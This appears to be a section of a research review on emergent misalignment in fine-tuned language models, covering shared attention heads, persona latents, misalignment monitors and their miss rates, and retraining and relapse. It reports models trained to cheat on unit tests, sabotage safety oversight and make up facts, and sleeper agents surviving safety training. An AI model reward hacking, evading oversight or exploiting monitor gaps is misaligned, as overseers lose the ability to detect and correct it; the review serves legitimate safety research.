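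Alignment training, as well as pretraining, may create part of what different harmful fine-tunes later have in common. Orgad and colleagues could separate harmful answers from general ability mainly in models that had been through alignment training, and in a series of OLMo checkpoints the separation grew gradually during that training. They think alignment training concentrates the mechanism for harmful answers in fewer weights.

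### Whether fine-tuning changes the same weights

Fine-tunes can depend on the same existing weights without changing the same weights. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites Arturi and colleagues (2025) as showing that different narrow tasks update overlapping low-rank subspaces, meaning their weight changes lie along a few common directions.

The paper's results suggest that these common directions matter only a little. The paper constructed eight shared directions from the weight changes of its three harmful fine-tunes, then prevented a new harmful fine-tune from changing the weights along them. This reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers, measured as a difference in log probability, by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for eight random directions. But the rate of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, so training can evidently produce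 most of the harm through other changes to the weights.

In the paper, merging four LoRA adapters, each trained separately on one domain, raised the log probability of misaligned answers by less than each of three of the four adapters did on its own. We would expect this if the adapters compete for the same weights. However, a single adapter's effect levels off early in training, so combining adapters with similar effects might not have raised the log probability further even without interference.

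LoRA's starting values can also make weight changes look alike. LoRA adds a product BA to the weights, usually with B starting at zero and A at random values. The first training step changes only B, so the weight change after that step can respond only to the input directions in A. Two fine-tunes that start with the same A share this restriction whatever their data contain. A harmless fine-tune with the same starting values would show how much of the similarity arises this way. Similarity between LoRA weights is also an unreliable guide to behaviour. Rao and colleagues sometimes saw it change during training, but these changes didn't consistently coincide with changes in misalignment.

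### Three attention heads in common

Similar directions in the residual stream could still come from different parts of the network. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) traced the misalignment direction to individual attention heads in three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice.

They first found each model's misalignment direction, using 50 pairs of answers, one aligned and one misaligned. They then ran the original model on the same prompts and replaced one attention head's output with the same head's output from the fine-tuned model. A head scored highly if this moved the activation at layer 23 towards the misalignment direction. They repeated this for all 368 heads in earlier layers and kept the five highest-scoring heads for each fine-tune.

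Three heads made the top five in all three models, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18. The expected number in common would be about 0.001 if every head were equally likely to make each list, but some heads affect layer 23 more than others whatever the training. The full rankings agreed only moderately, with rank correlations between 0.46 and 0.60. Haseeb and Tahir don't report a ranking for a benign fine-tune, so the same heads might also rank near the top after benign training.

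The search also made agreement more likely because all three models processed the same 50 pairs of answers, written by the medical model. Each direction partly represents the difference between those texts, which any version of Qwen would probably represent similarly.

To test whether the heads matter, Haseeb and Tahir had each harmful model write new answers while they replaced the output of its top five heads with the original model's output. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads in each layer as the top five.

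| Misaligned answers | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tune | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads restored | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads restored (average) | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

Restoring the chosen heads reduced misalignment more than restoring any of the random sets, and the answers stayed as coherent as before. The effect was large for finance and sports but less certain for medicine, where the advantage over random heads was 10.6 percentage points (95% interval 1.7 to 20.2). Each rate comes from 144 answers to only nine prompts.

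Heads in the same position could still do different things, so Haseeb and Tahir also swapped the outputs of the three common heads between models. They measured S, the model's preference for a prewritten misaligned answer over an aligned one, and calculated how much of the heads' effect another model's outputs could replace:

recovery = (S with the other model's heads − S with the original model's heads) / (S with its own heads − S with the original model's heads)

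A value of 0 means the transplanted outputs have no more effect than the original model's, and 1 means they work as well as the model's own. The average ranged from 0.59, for medical heads in the finance model, to 1.19, for sports heads in the medical model. The heads are therefore largely interchangeable on average, but results for individual prompts ranged from 0.02 to 2.73. The test used the same nine prompts as before and measured only preferences between fixed answers. Heads from a benign fine-tune would be a useful comparison, because they might also recover part of the effect.

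Replacing a head's output also replaces everything that earlier layers contributed to it. The three heads may therefore only pass on a common change that fine-tuning made in those layers. This would still be evidence that the fine-tunes converge, but not that they changed the heads themselves.

### How much a common starting point explains

Nearly all these comparisons use fine-tunes of the same original model, so some convergence is likely whether fine-tuning strengthens old features or builds new ones. Gradient descent from the same weights on similar data should make similar changes. Haseeb and Tahir also used the same random seed and almost the same settings for all three runs. Their datasets, which many other studies also use, come from a single research project and share an advice format.

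However, fine-tunes that share a starting point and a data generator don't always converge. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, used GPT-5.6 Sol to write three sets of harmless training examples. One set contains advice to share or keep research data. Models trained on it also gave advice that violated app users' privacy, and misaligned answers on privacy rose from at most 2.4% to 12–31% across four small Llama and Qwen models. The other two sets led to sexist answers and to dangerous advice about physical safety. With all three sets, the models gave misaligned answers to the standard emergent misalignment questions at most 2% of the time.

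For each original model, the misalignment directions from the three sets were almost perpendicular, although the fine-tunes had the same starting point and the same model had written their data. This makes it more likely that the convergence among broadly misaligned models reflects something about broad misalignment. However, Bakman and colleagues found each direction from answers to questions on a different subject, which would also make the directions less alike. Using answers to one mixed set of questions to find all three directions would remove this difference.

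Evidence from different model families is much weaker because directions, latents and heads in a Llama model have no direct counterparts in a Qwen model. Researchers can compare only what the features seem to mean. Kassem and colleagues found some agreement in meaning, with a toxic-persona latent and a refusal latent in harmful fine-tunes of both Llama and Qwen. But the latents that caused the most misalignment in Vetter and colleagues' four models ranged from a jailbreak persona to propagandistic praise. Jiralerspong and Bricken developed a crosscoder method for comparing different architectures. Training such a crosscoder on harmful fine-tunes from two families could test directly whether the same features rise in both.

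## Does the change appear before the behaviour, and can it be undone?

The five views lead to different expectations about timing and reversal. If harmful fine-tuning strengthens features the model already had, those features should start to rise before the model often behaves badly, and a little good training should lower them again. On the erosion view, recovery should be quick as long as the weakened features are still there. The change could last longer if fine-tuning builds new connections. This may happen in sleeper agents, whose hidden behaviour survived safety training. None of these expectations is strict. For example, retraining could leave a newly built feature in place and only stop it from activating, so a quick recovery doesn't prove that the feature was old.

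### A latent that rises before the test score

Wang and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples each and varied the share of bad ones. One series mixed secure with insecure code, and the other mixed correct with subtly incorrect health advice. In both series, the toxic persona latent was already much more active at 5% bad examples, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose above zero only at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

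Each result comes from a finished model, so "early" here refers to the amount of bad data, not time. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the latent rises before the behaviour during a single training run.

The two measures also differ in sensitivity. The judge rates how evil an answer is from 1 to 5, but the misalignment score counts only ratings of 4 and 5. If a small amount of bad data raised the typical rating from 1 to 2, the score would stay at zero even though the behaviour had changed. The latent's average activation has no threshold, so it can show a small change sooner.

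The standard questions may also have missed misalignment that was already there, as they did when Dubiński and colleagues trained models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary conversation. Even with 5% insecure code, their models gave misaligned answers when the prompt asked for a Python string, and with 20%, GPT-4o did so 22.3% of the time. Code was probably a clearer cue for bad behaviour in these mixtures than in Wang's, which also contained secure code. But the latent may still have reflected misalignment that already existed at 5%, rather than misalignment that would appear later.

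A similar doubt applies to Wang's reward-hacking model, a GPT-4o that was fine-tuned on 6,000 coding answers that cheated on unit tests (automatic checks on code). The model scored 0% on the main misalignment test. However, its toxic persona latent was more active than in a copy trained on honest solutions, though less active than in the broadly misaligned models.

Other tests showed that the model was already misbehaving. Compared with the honest copy, it more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, sabotaged safety oversight, and made up facts about events after its training data ended. Adding the toxic persona latent to the original GPT-4o increased the last two behaviours but not the first. The latent was therefore a useful sign of existing problems that the main test didn't cover, rather than a prediction of future ones.

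### How often a warning is false

Wang and colleagues don't report how often the toxic persona latent would raise a false alarm on new models. The best available figures come from *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, which tested several monitors on 468 checkpoints (saved copies of a model in training) from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. They trained each monitor to predict the rate of misaligned answers, using earlier fine-tuning runs on other datasets.

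| What the monitor measures | Safe checkpoints flagged | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along seven trait directions | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Movement along an "evil" persona vector | 25.5% | 3.7% |
| SAE latents | 19.9% | 31.8% |
| Overall drift | 2.0% | 24.0% |

The SAE had only 256 latents, compared with 2.1 million in OpenAI's, so we can infer little about the toxic persona latent from its poor result. The trait monitor's low false-alarm rate also needs careful interpretation, because nearly half of the checkpoints in the test were dangerous. If only one in 100 were, a rate of 2% would produce about two false alarms for every correct one.

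The trait monitor seldom gave advance warning. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 steps, far less than the ten steps between checkpoints. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, so they were arguably early warnings too.

The monitor's calibration doesn't hold for every kind of training. The monitor missed about 22% of the dangerous checkpoints when the researchers fine-tuned models by updating all the weights. It also failed on models that were misaligned from the start.

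### The narrow task comes first

Misaligned behaviour can also appear late in training, after the model has learned most of the narrow task. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code and compared them, checkpoint by checkpoint, with copies trained on secure code. Only two of the 12, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became broadly misaligned in both training runs. In the seven runs that produced misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the narrow task (range 75% to 100%) by the last checkpoint that showed no significant misalignment.

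This order is hard to reconcile with the simplest persona view, because if one strengthened character produced both the insecure code and the general malice, the two should grow together. The insecure code could still appear first if general malice requires the character to be strengthened further, since on most questions the model's ordinary answer is much more probable than a malicious one. Schreiber and Goldstein measured no features, so their results can't show whether a harmful persona was already growing stronger while the model learned to write insecure code. They could also have missed slight misalignment, because they treated any statistically insignificant difference as safe.

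They recommend stopping training early, but Zhang and colleagues tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and dataset, and none improved broad alignment without raising the training loss. Both findings can be true. Once a model writes insecure code on nearly every request, its success rate can hardly improve, but its loss can keep falling as it learns the exact wording of the training answers.

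### Recovery in about 120 examples

Wang and colleagues also tried to reverse emergent misalignment by fine-tuning the insecure-code version of GPT-4o on secure code. After 35 steps, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. The paper reports this as 120 examples, although 35 steps of four examples each would be 140.

Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misalignment after the same number of steps. But the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from the original domain more fully reverses the harmful training, while data from another domain mainly stops the misalignment from spreading. Progress was slower on tests of a wider range of bad behaviours. All the behaviours declined, but some had not returned to their starting levels after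 180 steps.

Later work supports the finding that the corrective data needn't resemble the harmful data. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built 12 datasets by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They misaligned a model by training it on bad answers from one dataset, retrained it on good answers from each of the 12, and tested it on 240 varied prompts. Most of the good datasets reduced misalignment to nearly zero, whichever task had caused it. Misalignment, however, usually spread most strongly to prompts with the same task as the bad answers. If one general change causes most of the broad misalignment, many kinds of good data should be able to reverse it, as they did here.

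However, some retraining fails. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training in self-recognition reduced the misalignment caused by three harmful datasets, all of which had impaired that skill. Training in a second skill reduced misalignment for the two datasets that had impaired it, but not for bad medical advice, which had improved it. The researchers conclude that retraining must restore something the harmful data damaged. The evidence is weak because it covers only two skills and three datasets, but it suggests that further harmless training isn't always enough.

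No one has found a clear point after which recovery becomes impossible. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) retrained every checkpoint of one misalignment run, using a method in which the model judges its own answers against ethical principles, and all of them returned to aligned behaviour. The method also corrected a sleeper agent once its bad behaviour had been switched on, but found no misalignment to correct while the agent was dormant. This may be one reason why safety training fails on sleeper agents, because training has no bad behaviour to penalise if the trigger never appears.

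### How answer length changed the result

In *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026), Rao and colleagues tested whether misalignment and recovery can be repeated. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B in three phases that alternated between bad and good data, starting with either one. The bad data were risky financial advice, and the good data were GPT-4o's safe answers to the same questions.

Rao and colleagues found that recovery depended on the relative lengths of the safe and risky answers. When the safe answers were much longer, recovery looked even easier than in Wang's experiment. The misaligned model recovered within 40 examples and then stayed aligned through another phase of harmful training. After they made the lengths similar, the near-instant recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

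The paper doesn't explain why length mattered so much. Longer answers contain more tokens, so 40 long answers provide more training than 40 short ones. The model may also have learned a habit of writing long, cautious answers that short pieces of risky advice did not easily undo.

The result is a good reason to distrust exact figures for the speed of recovery, including Wang's 120 examples. It is a weaker reason to doubt that recovery happens, since the model still cycled between misalignment and re-alignment after the correction. Askin and colleagues obtained recovery with tutoring, critiques and summaries as well as advice, so a single difference in length is less likely to explain everything. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), which studied repeated rounds in other models, also found that misalignment and re-alignment are not symmetric.

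Rao and colleagues also looked for an internal sign of the change. Earlier work had reported that the vectors in a rank-1 LoRA turn sharply at about the time misalignment appears. To detect such turns, they compared the vector v at step t with its values five steps before and after:

turn = cos(v_{t−5} − v_t, v_{t+5} − v_t)

A value of −1 means the vector is moving in a straight line, and +1 means it has reversed course. The first phase had one clear peak, near step 200, but it did not coincide with a change in misalignment. Later phases had many peaks, whether the model was getting better or worse.

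This is evidence against using turns in LoRA weights as a warning sign, but it has little bearing on the persona view, because Rao and colleagues didn't measure any features. A feature can grow stronger without any turn. If v moves from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and then (3, 0), the formula gives −1 throughout, although the adapter's push along that direction has tripled. The vector can also turn because the model is learning a new format.

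### Restored or only overridden

A re-aligned model may have lost the harmful change, or it may have gained a second change that cancels the first. The difference matters if the model later undergoes new harmful training. In the invented model with a harmful drive and an assistant's protection, the harmful fine-tune has a drive of 3 and a protection of 1. Retraining could return these to their original values of 0 and 3, or it could leave the drive at 3 and raise the protection to 3. The model behaves well in both cases. If new harmful training then adds 2 to the drive, the restored model still behaves well because its drive of 2 is below its protection of 3, but the overridden model does not, because its drive is now 5 and its protection is still 3.

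The most direct evidence on whether the change can be undone comes from Wang and colleagues, who tracked the latents that control misalignment while they retrained the insecure-code model. The latents' activation fell along with the misalignment score. When they retrained the model on health advice, however, the toxic persona latent stayed above its original level and the model still wrote insecure code, which suggests that health advice only partly restored the model. Steering can also re-align a model, for example by adding back the assistant persona latent, but this only overrides the misalignment, since the weights don't change.

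Features behind good behaviour can apparently survive fine-tuning in much the same way. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) studied models that had lost their refusals through fine-tuning on harmless data. Even after 5,000 examples of this training, 50 safety examples restored safe behaviour. A fixed prefix partly restored it without any training. The prefix contained no safety knowledge, so the researchers conclude that fine-tuning had not erased the relevant representations. This fits a modest form of the erosion view, in which fine-tuning makes aligned features less active without destroying them.

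Another way to look for lasting effects of harmful training is to measure how quickly a re-aligned model relapses. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained models on misaligned answers for different lengths of time, then on benign answers until their misalignment scores were back near the starting level, and then on misaligned answers again. Models with a longer first harmful phase relapsed faster, even though the scores were matched at the start of the last phase. Answer length can't easily explain this trend, because the models had all seen the same kinds of data.

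Their theory offers an explanation. Let S be the probability of an aligned answer, p⁺ the model's distribution over answers when it behaves well, p⁻ its distribution when it behaves badly, and q the distribution of the training answers. In a simplified case with one-token answers, a training step changes S in proportion to

S(1 − S) × [(p⁺ − p⁻) · q − S‖p⁺‖² + (1 − S)‖p⁻‖²]

The first term in the brackets is the pull of the training data. The other two describe a rebound, a tendency to move away from whichever kind of behaviour currently dominates.

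Suppose there are two bad answers, A and B, and the harmful data contain only A. When a model with no harmful training misbehaves, which is rare, it might choose each answer half the time, so the first term is −0.5. A re-aligned model might misbehave just as rarely but choose A 90% of the time when it does, so the term is −0.9. The same harmful data then pull the re-aligned model towards misalignment almost twice as strongly, although a test of how often each model misbehaves would show no difference.

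Huang and colleagues can't measure these distributions in a full-sized model, so they present the experiments only as consistent with the theory. Faster relapse could also come from a persona feature that is still slightly raised. The experiments started from base models with only brief instruction training, and models with extensive safety training might keep either less or more of the harmful change.

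A smaller effect remains on prompts that resemble the harmful data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. The model looked aligned on the standard questions, but when a system prompt asked for a Python template, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate on the standard questions. This is roughly ten answers out of 2,400, so the retraining also removed most, but not all, of the conditional misalignment.

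Harmful behaviour can also return through other directions in the same layer. This happened in the *BLOCK-EM* experiments, where misalignment came back despite the penalty on harmful latents. Penalising the other directions as well reduced it again. A model has therefore not necessarily recovered when its known latents return to their original levels, because the harmful tendency may depend on latents that nobody has checked.
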